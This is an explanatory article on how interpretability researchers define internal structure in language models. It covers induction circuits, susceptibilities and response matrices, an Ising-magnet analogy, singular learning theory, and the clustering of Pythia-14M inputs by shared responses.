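# Defining internal structure in neural networks: clusters of model responses and the alternatives

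## What do researchers mean by the internal structure of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training automatically sets these numbers by correcting the function's outputs on many examples, and nobody specifies in advance how the network should do its task. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out how the trained network does it. They use "internal structure" to mean, roughly, whatever organisation inside the network explains its behaviour. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on steering that organisation through the choice of training data, describes the goal as reverse-engineering the structures that determine how a model behaves on inputs outside its training data. Most researchers would accept that description, but they disagree about what counts as such a structure and how to tell when they have found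 one.

### How a language model computes

Most of the work on this question concerns language models, which assign probabilities to the next token in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. One tokenizer splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength". The text before a token is its context. In much of the work on structure, researchers group *inputs*. An input here means a context x together with the token y that follows it, although the network itself receives only x and computes a probability for every possible y.

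The network's adjustable numbers are its weights, written together as w. The probability that a network with weights w gives to the next token y after the text x is p(y | x, w). The loss on one input is −log p(y | x, w), where y is the actual next token. This loss is about 0.69 if the network gives that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of one in a hundred. The overall loss L(w) is the average over the training distribution q, the mix of texts from which the training examples come. Training lowers L(w) through a long series of small changes to w.

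Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the running list at every position, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old)),

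leaving out a rescaling step. The running sum h is the residual stream. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. The attention part moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel.

A head first computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position up to and including it. It then compares the query with the keys and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. Finally, it takes a "value" from each position, adds the values in those proportions, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Where a head takes information from is therefore separate from what information it moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this distinction central to the study of these models.

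All the intermediate numbers in such a computation are activations. They change with every text, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

### The Pile and the Pythia models

Many researchers expect a network's structure to mirror patterns in its training data, so they prefer models whose data they can inspect. The usual dataset is the Pile, which contains 825 GiB of mostly English text. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (*The Pile*, 2021) assembled it from 22 sources at EleutherAI, an open research group. Filtered web pages make up 18 per cent of it by weight, biomedical articles 14 per cent, code from GitHub a little under 8 per cent, algebra and arithmetic problems 1.2 per cent, and emails from the Enron corporation 0.14 per cent. The smaller sources matter more than their size suggests, because code, mathematical typesetting and email headers follow rigid local conventions, and a network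 can lower its loss a good deal by learning them.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) introduced a suite of 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, every model saw the data in the same order, and the team published 154 snapshots of each model from across its training. The suite later gained smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) lists ten sizes, the smallest with 14 million parameters, and adds nine training runs for each of five sizes, changing only the random starting weights and the composition of the batches. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) mostly studies the 14-million-parameter model, Pythia-14M, which is tiny compared with current commercial systems and so is practical to measure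 exhaustively.

### Why a list of weights is not yet an account of structure

A network's weights describe it completely, in the sense that anyone who has them can compute every output it will ever give, but they don't explain those outputs. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but a person cannot read, and the network's architecture to the machine. The analogy fails in one respect. Training produces the weights directly, so there was "never anything like source code in the middle", as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. Someone who decompiles ordinary software can, in principle, compare the result with what the programmer wrote. A trained network has no such original, so a proposed account of its structure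 needs some other standard of correctness.

Size is one obstacle to understanding a network. Elhage and colleagues took about the simplest language model that still has attention, a single layer of heads with no MLP, and rewrote its weights so that each number had a plain meaning. One table gives how strongly each token attends to each other token, and another gives how much attending to a token raises or lowers the probability of each possible next token. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but with a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues concede that they are "left with a giant pile of cards". They compare this to understanding a large database, where one can know what a query does without being able to hold the contents in mind.

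A subtler obstacle is that many different lists of weights describe the same function. Suppose someone multiplies everything that the layers write into the residual stream by a rotation matrix, and applies the reverse rotation wherever a layer reads from it. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyse, the two operations cancel, so every output stays the same even though almost all the weights have changed. A claim about the network's structure ought to remain true after this change, but a claim about the seventeenth coordinate of the stream may not, because it depends on how the network is written down.

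The parts that engineers built into a network don't settle what its internal structure is. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons, heads and layers are poor places to carve a network "at its joints". Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and a head may show no sign of a role because another head already fills it. Researchers still need to pick out some part of a network in order to measure anything, and they use the word *component* for any chosen subset of the weights, such as one attention head. Whether a component coincides with a real unit of the computation is an open question each time.

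### Features and circuits

When researchers talk informally about structure, they mostly use two words, "feature" and "circuit". Both became common with *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks that a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah published in 2020. According to *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the essay made three speculative claims: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

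A feature, informally, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket is open". A "direction" is a particular combination of activations, and the corresponding feature is present to the degree that the activations point that way. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and influences how the model acts on it. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Researchers disagree about how settled the meaning of "feature" is.

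A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues note that research on circuits has split in two. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and layers that reproduces a given ability across a dataset, while others trace how features combine to produce the output on one text. The circuits they find can look quite different.

### The standard example: the induction circuit

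The best understood circuit in language models predicts how repeated text will continue. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the text reaches "the" again, "cat" is a good guess for the next word. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, define an *induction pattern* as a token sequence of the form u v … u v, where v follows u at most 5 per cent of the time overall. The cap excludes pairs so common that a network could predict v from u alone.

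Take the text "the cat sat down, and then the". The circuit continues it as follows.

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that earlier token into the stream. The position of "cat" now holds two pieces of information: the token here is "cat", and the token before it was "the".
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final "the" compares its query with the keys of earlier positions. The query matches positions whose preceding token was "the". Because of the first step, "cat" is such a position.
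3. The induction head copies "cat" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

One layer is too few because the steps must happen in order. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that before the first step, the position of "cat" and the final "the" have no information in common, so the query has nothing to match. A one-layer model can only copy more crudely, by making a token it has already seen more likely to appear again wherever it plausibly fits. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models and none in one-layer models. They also gave a two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places, which they could not have done using a stored table of familiar phrases.

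In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) admit that the earlier paper was vague, having named induction heads after "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms" that tended to occur together. They replace this with a test on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and if its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. The test covers only behaviour, so they had to establish the link to the mechanism separately, which they could do in small models without MLPs. They also argue that such heads account for most of a model's ability to use its context. They rate their evidence for this as strong and causal in those small models, but only correlational in large ones.

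*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Which induction heads a researcher finds therefore depends on the test. A test on random tokens is well suited to finding token-copying heads but probably not the other kind, because random tokens have no meaning to copy.

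The induction circuit is the obvious benchmark for a definition of structure because researchers know exactly which heads form it in one small model. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLPs. With layers and heads numbered from zero, the circuit consists of the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, and head 0:5, which attends to the current token. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether its method, which doesn't use attention patterns, would separate these five heads from the other eleven. The method did so in four separately trained copies of the model.

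### Three questions for any definition

Recovering a known circuit is encouraging, but a method that does so could still produce many false positives. Researchers who define structure have to address three questions.

Definitions of internal structure differ in whether they can be applied directly. Anyone can run Olsson and colleagues' test for induction heads on any transformer and read off the result. But a mathematically precise definition may still rely on quantities that can't be measured. Gordon and colleagues define the patterns in a body of text through the exact probability of every continuation after every context. Nobody knows these probabilities, so Gordon and colleagues must infer the patterns from something they can observe.

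A method for finding internal structure should find none where none exists. Probing, a common interpretability technique, can fail this test. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a probe trained in the ordinary way can learn to attach the correct labels even to random representations, so its success alone is weak evidence about the network. They therefore penalised complicated probes and compared the results with those from the same network before training. Elhage and colleagues took a similar precaution when they measured how strongly one head feeds into another, subtracting the amount that random matrices of the same shape would show. Clustering methods need such a control as much as probes do, since many of them will divide almost any cloud of points into groups.

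A definition of internal structure is identifiable if two researchers who apply it to the same network get the same answer. Identifiability is different from agreement between networks. Van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and found just moderate agreement on individual multiple-choice answers, with a score of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If a definition gives two such models different structures, the models may really differ, but if two researchers find different structures in the same model, the problem is in the definition or the choices it leaves open.

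Researchers take four main positions on what internal structure is. Baker and colleagues define it as whatever causes common responses. They measure how each component responds when the data shift slightly towards an input, a quantity called a susceptibility, and later work groups the inputs that produce the same responses. Others define structure as the simplest set of parts that add up to the network. One way to find such parts is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses activations as sums of a few directions. A third group starts with a short algorithm and says that the network has that algorithm's structure if interventions on the two have matching effects. Many other researchers work without a formal definition because they think it is too early to settle on one.

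## How can a model's responses define its structure?

Baker and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus take their definition of structure from condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Physicists in this field define a system's internal structure as whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside disturbances. For example, a physicist cannot follow every atom in a magnet, but can apply a weak magnetic field and measure how strongly the whole sample responds. Baker and colleagues apply this definition to neural networks, using changes in the training data as the disturbances.

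Wang and colleagues describe the definition as a recipe that physics and biology share. Researchers choose a set of stimuli and a set of observables, which are quantities they can measure or compute from the state of the system. They record every observable after every stimulus in a table and look for observables that rise and fall together.

The precedent in biology is the gene module. Biologists expose cells to chemicals or change their surroundings, and record how active each gene becomes. A module is a group of genes whose activity is highly correlated across all the samples. If a gene of unknown function rises and falls with genes that repair DNA, a biologist will suspect that it helps with repair too. This inference is called "guilt by association". It can be wrong. For example, a single stress can set off two separate processes, so that genes with different functions respond together.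 Researchers can measure the pattern of responses directly, but this definition uses "structure" to mean the cause of that pattern, which they have to infer.

### A wall inside a magnet

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, try the recipe on a system whose structure they built themselves. They use the Ising model, a standard simplification of a magnet. Each site of a square grid holds a spin s, which is either +1 or −1, and the energy of a configuration w is

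H(w) = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring sites and J is a positive constant, here 1. Neighbours that agree lower the energy. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−βH(w)). The number β is the inverse temperature, and the larger it is, the more probable low-energy configurations become. At small β the spins are close to random, and at large β nearly all of them align. The change happens around a critical value of about 0.44.

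Suppose a weak field of strength h pushes one spin, the probe, towards +1. Its neighbours tend to follow, then their neighbours, and the total spin M of some region of the grid shifts a little. The susceptibility of M is the rate at which its average changes as h rises from zero. We can find the susceptibility without applying the field because, by the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, it equals β times the covariance of M and the probe spin in the undisturbed system. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. So if a region and a probe fluctuate together without the field, the region will also follow when a field pushes the probe.

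Elliott and Murfet first divided a 20 × 20 grid down the middle with a wall of inactive sites, leaving a one-site gap, and placed a probe in the left half. At high temperatures the probe hardly covaries with either half. Around β = 0.35, its covariance with its own half is more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the wall is obvious. Near the critical value the ratio drops towards one, because correlations reach far enough to pass through the gap. The responses therefore reveal the wall only within a certain temperature range, even though it is always there.

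Their second experiment uses several probes and several observables. The grid has walls round its edge and one horizontal wall across its right half, which divides it into three regions. A is the left half, B is the top right and C is the bottom right. B and C are both open to A, but the wall separates them from each other. Elliott and Murfet placed two probes in each region and computed each probe's covariance with the total spin of each region, using 20,000 samples at β = 0.44. The approximate results were as follows.

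| Probe | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probe in A (upper part) | 25 to 41 | 15 | 3 |
| Second probe in A (lower part) | 25 to 41 | 4 | 13 |
| Both probes in B | 11 to 16 | 25 to 41 | 0 to 1 |
| Both probes in C | 11 to 16 | 0 to 1 | 25 to 41 |

Every probe covaries most with its own region. The near-zero entries show that B and C have almost no influence on each other, and the moderate entries in the first column show that A connects them. The table also shows some of the layout inside A, even though A has only one column, because A's upper probe covaries with B and its lower probe with C.

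However, this result depends on Elliott and Murfet having drawn regions whose borders follow the wall. Covariances add, so if they had merged B and C into one region, its column would have been the sum of the last two. The probes in B and the probes in C would then have had nearly the same pair of numbers, and the table would not have shown the wall between them. A response matrix can therefore show a division only if the observables are fine enough to distinguish its two sides.

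### Making a trained network fluctuate

To apply the same recipe to a network, Baker and colleagues need a counterpart for each part of the magnet.

| Magnet | Network |
|---|---|
| Configuration of spins | List of weights w |
| Energy H(w) | Loss L(w) |
| Probability proportional to exp(−βH) | Local posterior |
| Field on one spin | Extra weight on one input in the data |
| Total spin of a region | Rise in loss when only one component changes |

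The magnet fluctuates by itself, but the weights w* of a trained network stay where training left them. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a cloud of slightly different networks around the trained one. The *local posterior* gives each list of weights a probability proportional to

exp{ −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² }.

The first term makes weights with low loss more probable. n is the number of data points and β is again an inverse temperature. Their product sets how steeply the probability falls as the loss rises. The second term penalises distance from the trained weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the cloud would spread to networks that solve the task in quite different ways. The name comes from Bayesian statistics, where a posterior is the probability of each setting of a model given the data.

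The stimulus is a small change in the data. Suppose that a fraction h of the training distribution now goes to a single input (x, y). The loss becomes

L_h(w) = (1 − h)L(w) + hℓ(w),

where ℓ(w) is the loss on that input. As h rises, the loss changes at the rate ℓ − L, the input's loss relative to the average.

The observable belongs to one component C. Write the weights as w = (u, v), with v for the weights in C and u for all the others. The component observable is

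φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*)[L(w) − L(w*)].

The factor δ(u − u*) restricts the calculation to networks in which every weight outside C keeps its trained value. The rest, called the component loss, is how much the overall loss rises when only C changes.

The susceptibility is then the rate at which the average component loss changes when the data shift towards the input, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩_h/dh, taken at h = 0.

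The angle brackets stand for an average over the local posterior, with L_h in place of L. This average is a ratio, with an integral of φ_C times the exponential on top and a normalising constant underneath. When h increases, the exponential changes at −nβ(ℓ − L) times its own value. The top of the ratio therefore contributes −nβ⟨φ_C(ℓ − L)⟩ to the derivative, and the normalising constant contributes +nβ⟨φ_C⟩⟨ℓ − L⟩. Dividing by nβ gives

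χ = −( ⟨φ_C(ℓ − L)⟩ − ⟨φ_C⟩⟨ℓ − L⟩ ) = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ − L].

This is the fluctuation–dissipation theorem again. The minus sign appears because the field in the magnet subtracts from the energy, whereas extra data add to the loss.

The formula makes the definition practical because the covariance can be computed from the posterior for the original data alone. Measuring a susceptibility directly would mean changing the training data and working out a new posterior for each input. The formula also covers larger changes to the mix of data, because the susceptibility to a shift towards GitHub code, for example, is the average susceptibility of inputs from GitHub.

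### Sampling the nearby networks

Nobody can compute averages over the local posterior exactly, so Baker and colleagues estimate them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The method starts at the trained weights and repeats a small random step:

v_next = v − (ε/2)[ nβ∇L_m(v) + γ(v − v*) ] + noise.

L_m is the loss on a small batch of data, ε is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, as in ordinary training. The γ term pulls them back towards their trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. Over many steps, the weights visit different settings roughly in proportion to their probability under the local posterior.

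Each estimate needs two kinds of run. One changes only the weights in C, because φ_C requires everything else to stay fixed. The other changes all the weights, because the normalising constant in the derivation covers the whole network. The estimate is

χ ≈ −(average of component loss × relative loss, first run) + (average component loss, first run) × (average relative loss, second run).

Elliott and Murfet point out that this combines two distributions, so it is not quite an ordinary covariance. It is the sum of two terms. The first is minus the covariance within the first run. The second is minus the average component loss times the difference between the input's average relative loss in the first run and in the second. An input can therefore have a large susceptibility partly because its loss responds differently to changes in C than to changes in the whole network.

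Baker and colleagues used four runs of 100 samples each, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, for single inputs in their small two-layer model. Every component needs its own runs, so the cost grows with the number of components. Analyzing one snapshot of Pythia-410M, with all 384 heads, cost about $2,000, and analyzing one of Pythia-1.4B cost about $5,000. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that estimates from finite data approach the true susceptibilities in a suitable limit. But the proof assumes exact averages over the posterior, and Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as the main limitation of their method.

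### A small example, and what the signs mean

Suppose that the sampler has produced four equally likely versions of a network that differ only in component C, and that the run over all the weights gives the same average relative losses. For two inputs, A and B, the numbers are:

| Sample | Component loss | Relative loss of A | Relative loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
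| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For input A, the products of component loss and relative loss are 0, 2, 0 and 2, which average 1. The two losses separately average 0.5 and 1, and the product of these averages is 0.5. The covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the susceptibility is −0.5. For input B, every product is zero and both losses average 0.5. The covariance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the susceptibility is +0.25.

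Baker and colleagues then centre the values for each component by subtracting their mean over all inputs. Here the mean is −0.125, and the centred susceptibilities are −0.375 and +0.375.

In samples 2 and 4, the changes to C make the network worse overall and especially bad at predicting A. Presumably C was helping with A before the change. Baker and colleagues therefore read a negative susceptibility as a sign that the component *expresses* the continuation, meaning it promotes y after x. But the changes that damage the network overall reduce B's relative loss. They read a positive susceptibility as a sign that the component *suppresses* the continuation, either by lowering its probability directly or by promoting a competitor.

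The reading is reasonable, but a positive susceptibility shows only that the component helps with this input less than with a typical one, because the relative loss compares an input with the average. The component may or may not also work against the continuation. Suppose that damage to a head raises the average loss by 2, the loss on one input by 3 and the loss on another by 1. The head helps with both inputs, but the second has a positive susceptibility because its relative loss falls by 1 when the component loss rises. Centring does not remove the problem, because it also compares each input with the average. Baker and colleagues also looked for a link between susceptibilities and an older measure of promotion and suppression, which tracks how much a neuron directly raises or lowers a token's score, and found no simple relation.

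### Structure as a pattern in a table

The susceptibilities form the response matrix, which has one row for each input and one column for each component. Baker and colleagues formally define internal structure, to first order, as the linear-algebraic structure of this matrix.

If every row in a matrix of responses is a multiple of the same list of numbers, the matrix has rank one, which means that the components respond to all inputs in the same proportions. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of such rank-one patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern pairs a set of inputs with a set of components that respond to them together. Baker and colleagues used a close relative of this method, principal component analysis, and in their small model the second strongest pattern set the induction circuit apart from the other heads. The patterns can also serve as a starting point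 for grouping individual inputs.

Elliott and Murfet show that, apart from the factor nβ, the response matrix is the table of first derivatives of the average component losses with respect to the mix of training data. "To first order" therefore means that the matrix gives the effect of each small change in the data separately, and that these effects add up. It leaves out any effect that two changes have only in combination.

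Baker and colleagues began with the definition from physics, in which structure causes the pattern of responses, but the formal definition makes structure the pattern itself. This change lets anyone with a sampler estimate structure. It also means that two networks with the same response matrix have the same structure by definition, even if they work differently inside. A researcher needs a further argument to infer the mechanism from the matrix.

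The matrix also depends on the components, observable and inputs that the analyst chooses beforehand. If two circuits share one attention head, a matrix with whole heads as columns will merge them, just as a single region covering B and C would have hidden the wall. Baker and colleagues use the component loss as the observable, but the covariance formula works for any quantity that depends on the weights, including the loss on some other input. A head that matters only in Finnish text will look unremarkable if nearly all the inputs are in English.

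Some of the choices are more technical. The product nβ and the penalty γ control how far the samples stray from the trained weights, and the experiment with the gap in the wall shows how much a temperature can matter. Analysts also have to rescale the columns, because the sampler leaves out a factor that depends on the component but not on the input. Dividing each column by its standard deviation puts the columns on a common scale, but Elliott and Murfet note that it also erases real differences in how strongly the components respond.

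### Why the shape of the loss might reveal the computation

Baker and colleagues chose the component loss as their observable because its average measures the shape of the loss around a solution. The standard measure of that shape is the *local learning coefficient*, usually written λ. Researchers estimate it as

λ ≈ nβ[ ⟨L(w)⟩ − L(w*) ],

which is the average rise in loss over the local posterior, multiplied by nβ.

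For a model with a single weight w, the coefficient λ is 1/2 if the loss rises from its minimum as w², and 1/4 if it rises as w⁴, which is much flatter at the bottom. If the loss doesn't depend on the weight, λ is 0. A model with d weights whose loss curves upwards in every direction has a coefficient of d/2, so one can think of 2λ as an effective number of parameters. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss stays flat or nearly flat, so their coefficients are lower than d/2.

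Taking the same average while varying only the weights in C gives that component its own learning coefficient. A susceptibility is then roughly the rate at which a component's effective complexity changes as the data shift. The influence function, an older statistical tool, measures the effect of one data point, but it requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impossible when some directions are perfectly flat. A covariance doesn't require this inverse, which is a large part of its appeal for neural networks.

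Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with flat directions, explains why the coefficient matters for learning. The posterior probability in a small region around a solution is approximately exp(−nL − λ log n), where n is the number of training examples, L is the average training loss at the solution, and λ is the coefficient. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient becomes relatively more probable as n increases. Bayesian learning can therefore favor one of two solutions that make identical predictions, if the loss has a different shape around each.

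In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) argue that the shape of the loss around a solution encodes how the solution computes its answers. They develop the idea for simple programs written as Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A second machine runs the program by looking up its rules, with a small chance of misreading each entry in the table. Varying these chances gives a continuous space around every program, and a loss over that space whose shape one can study.

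For each entry i in the table of rules, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry leads to a wrong answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani prove that the second derivatives of a function with the same learning coefficient as the loss are proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. Two entries therefore have a nonzero second derivative exactly when a misreading of either one alone can lead to a wrong answer on the same input. If a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with separate rules, no input depends on both sets of rules. The table of second derivatives then has a block of zeros between the two sets, much like the near-zero entries between B and C in the magnet.

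They also work through a machine that accepts any string containing the letter A. Its table of rules has 30 possible alterations. On six short strings, 24 of these have no effect to second order, and in two other directions the effects of several alterations cancel out, leaving four directions in which the function curves. One of the four belongs to the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state while it reads an A, which is essential to the task. Elliott and Murfet describe unpublished work that extends such results to susceptibilities. When a Turing machine consists of a controller and two subroutines for different classes of symbol, the parts of the response matrix that link one subroutine to the other have rank at most two.

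Murfet and Troiani's general hypothesis, which they call *structural Bayesianism*, is that Bayesian learning can favour one internal organisation over another, as well as one set of predictions over another. Nobody has a general formal definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with, so they must rely on examples. The geometry also depends on the machine that runs the program. If that machine recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a stored table, the structure of that part no longer affects the loss. Murfet and Troiani consider this dependence appropriate because they hold that structure belongs to the running of a program and not to its text.

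Murfet and Troiani also acknowledge that there are many ways to turn discrete programs into a continuous space, and they expect most of them to produce no precise relation between the shape of the loss and the structure of the program. Their own construction produces one because they designed it so that small changes correspond to meaningful errors in the computation, but nobody designed the weights of a transformer that way. They argue that a small change to a weight is still a local change to the computation, and that flat directions therefore show which parts can compensate for one another. That is plausible, but some flat directions exist whatever the model computes. For example, in any attention head, one can double the weights that produce the values and halve the weights that write the result without changing any output.

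Such changes can also affect the response matrix. Doubling some weights and halving others changes the distances between lists of weights, so the penalty on distance from w* shapes the cloud of nearby networks differently. The same function can therefore have different susceptibilities depending on how its weights are scaled. Rotating the residual stream of a simplified transformer, however, preserves all these distances, so it leaves the local posterior, and therefore every susceptibility, essentially unchanged.

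## How are inputs with common responses grouped into clusters?

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gordon and colleagues presented a way to group similar rows of the response matrix. Each row belongs to one input, so each group is a set of inputs with a common response. They call the approach spectroscopy, after the methods chemists use to infer the make-up of a substance's molecules from the frequencies of light they absorb. A molecule absorbs strongly at certain frequencies because it has normal modes, patterns of vibration that each have their own frequency. Gordon and colleagues look for a language model's counterpart to normal modes in its training data.

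### Modes of the data

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) defines modes using a table with one column for every context of some fixed length and one row for every token. The entry in column x and row y is q(y | x), the probability that y follows x in the training data. Each column is multiplied by the square root of its context's probability, so that common contexts count for more. Singular value decomposition then writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, which are the *modes*.

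A mode has three parts. The context pattern v gives a weight to each context, the continuation pattern u gives a weight to each token, and the singular value s measures the strength of the mode. After dividing the column weights back out, we have

q(y | x) = Σ sᵢ vᵢ(x) uᵢ(y),

where i runs over the modes. A mode adds to the probability of y after x when both weights have the same sign, and subtracts from it when the signs differ.

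The simplest mode is what Chen and Murfet call an absolute bigram, in which a context x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else. Its context pattern involves only x, its continuation pattern involves only y, and its singular value is the square root of the probability of x. In a collective bigram, several contexts are always followed by the same y, and y follows no other context.

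Real text contains looser versions of these. Chen and Murfet counted token sequences in the Pile and decomposed the resulting tables. One mode for two-token contexts links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another links an opening bracket and a Roman numeral, such as "(ii", to the closing bracket. In both modes, many contexts have equal weights and one continuation far outweighs the others. Chen and Murfet left out the weighting of the columns, so these modes are only a rough guide to the ones in the definition.

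### An example with full stops

Gordon and colleagues work through a small case where a sentence has just ended with a full stop and the text continues with either a capitalised word or a newline. Suppose there are three equally common contexts. The first always continues with a capitalised word and the second always with a newline. The third is ambiguous, and we give each continuation a probability of one half. The decomposition has two modes.

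| Mode | Singular value | Weights on the contexts | Weights on the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.71 | Equal on all three | Equal on capital and newline |
| Contrast | 0.58 | Positive on the first, negative on the second, zero on the third | Positive on capital, negative on newline |

The shared mode contributes one half to every probability. In the first context, the contrast mode adds one half to the capital and subtracts one half from the newline, which gives probabilities of one and zero. In the second context, it does the reverse. The contrast mode has no effect on the ambiguous context, and Gordon and colleagues show that this is true however that context's probability is split between the two continuations.

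### From modes to susceptibilities

A susceptibility is a covariance with an input's relative loss, so if we can write that loss as a weighted sum of other quantities, the susceptibility is the same weighted sum of the responses to those quantities. Gordon and colleagues do this with pairs of patterns, one context pattern i and one continuation pattern j. The result is

χ(x, y) = Σ aᵢⱼ(x, y) χᵢⱼ − χ̄, with aᵢⱼ(x, y) = vᵢ(x) uⱼ(y).

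Here χ(x, y) is the input's row of the response matrix, and χᵢⱼ lists the components' responses to the pair of patterns. The last term, χ̄, is the same for every input. The coefficients aᵢⱼ, called propensities, measure how closely the input follows each pair of patterns.

The formula separates the data from the network, since the propensities depend only on the training data and the responses χᵢⱼ are the same for every input. Baker and colleagues separate the whole response matrix in the same way, writing it as the product of a matrix that links data to modes and a matrix that links modes to components.

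Two inputs can therefore have similar rows because their propensities are similar, which Gordon and colleagues describe as y following x for similar reasons. The rows will also be similar if the propensities differ only for pairs of patterns to which the network barely responds. The reasons then differ, but the difference has little effect on the network's responses.

The propensities in the full-stop example show both possibilities. Each column below combines a context pattern with a continuation pattern. The table omits a third context pattern, which has a singular value of zero and so has no effect on the probabilities.

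| Input | Shared context, shared continuation | Shared context, contrast continuation | Contrast context, shared continuation | Contrast context, contrast continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital after the first context | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Capital after the ambiguous context | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Newline after the second context | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |

If a network and all the nearby networks the sampler visits each make the same predictions after all three contexts, the network's responses to the contrast context pattern and the omitted pattern are zero. The two capitals then get identical rows, even though one was certain and the other had a probability of one half. These inputs can move apart if further training makes the network distinguish the contexts.

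Gordon and colleagues propose that a cluster forms when many inputs have a large propensity for one mode (a context pattern with its own continuation pattern) and the network responds strongly to that mode. Their example doesn't quite fit this account. The capital after the first context and the newline after the second have the same propensities for both modes, 0.71 and 0.87, and only the mixed pairs in the middle columns distinguish them. Yet in Pythia-14M, capitalised words after a full stop and newlines after a full stop fall into different clusters. The formula allows for this, but it is too simple to say that each cluster corresponds to one mode.

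Inputs may also lie close together even when their mixtures of responses are quite different. Gordon and colleagues measured only 32 components in Pythia-14M, so each row has 32 numbers, while there are far more pairs of patterns. Different mixtures can therefore add up to nearly the same row.

Chen and Murfet give some reasons to expect a network to ignore many of the weaker modes. A network can memorise only so many rare pairs of context and continuation, and once it reaches that limit, small changes to its weights will do little to improve its predictions for the rest. They also expect networks to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. They prove that if small changes to the weights cannot exploit the weaker modes, removing those modes from the data hardly affects the sampler's path. But the theorem assumes this condition, and their arguments that it holds are informal.

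Nobody can check the whole account directly, because the modes depend on the true probability of every continuation. Gordon and colleagues therefore treat the link between clusters and modes as a hypothesis. They can still look for clusters in the rows and see whether the inputs in each cluster have anything in common.

### Preparing the inputs

Gordon and colleagues drew 60,000 inputs from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and estimated their susceptibilities. Sampling the parts equally overrepresents the small ones. Enron emails, for example, are a tiny fraction of the Pile but make up nearly 8 per cent of this sample, and at least eight of the clusters consist of fragments of Enron email addresses, such as "ECT" and "HOU". A more representative sample would contain far fewer of these fragments and might not yield the same clusters.

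The sampler is another source of uncertainty. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report that the sampler's standard settings move each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. The responses may therefore partly describe networks unlike the trained one.

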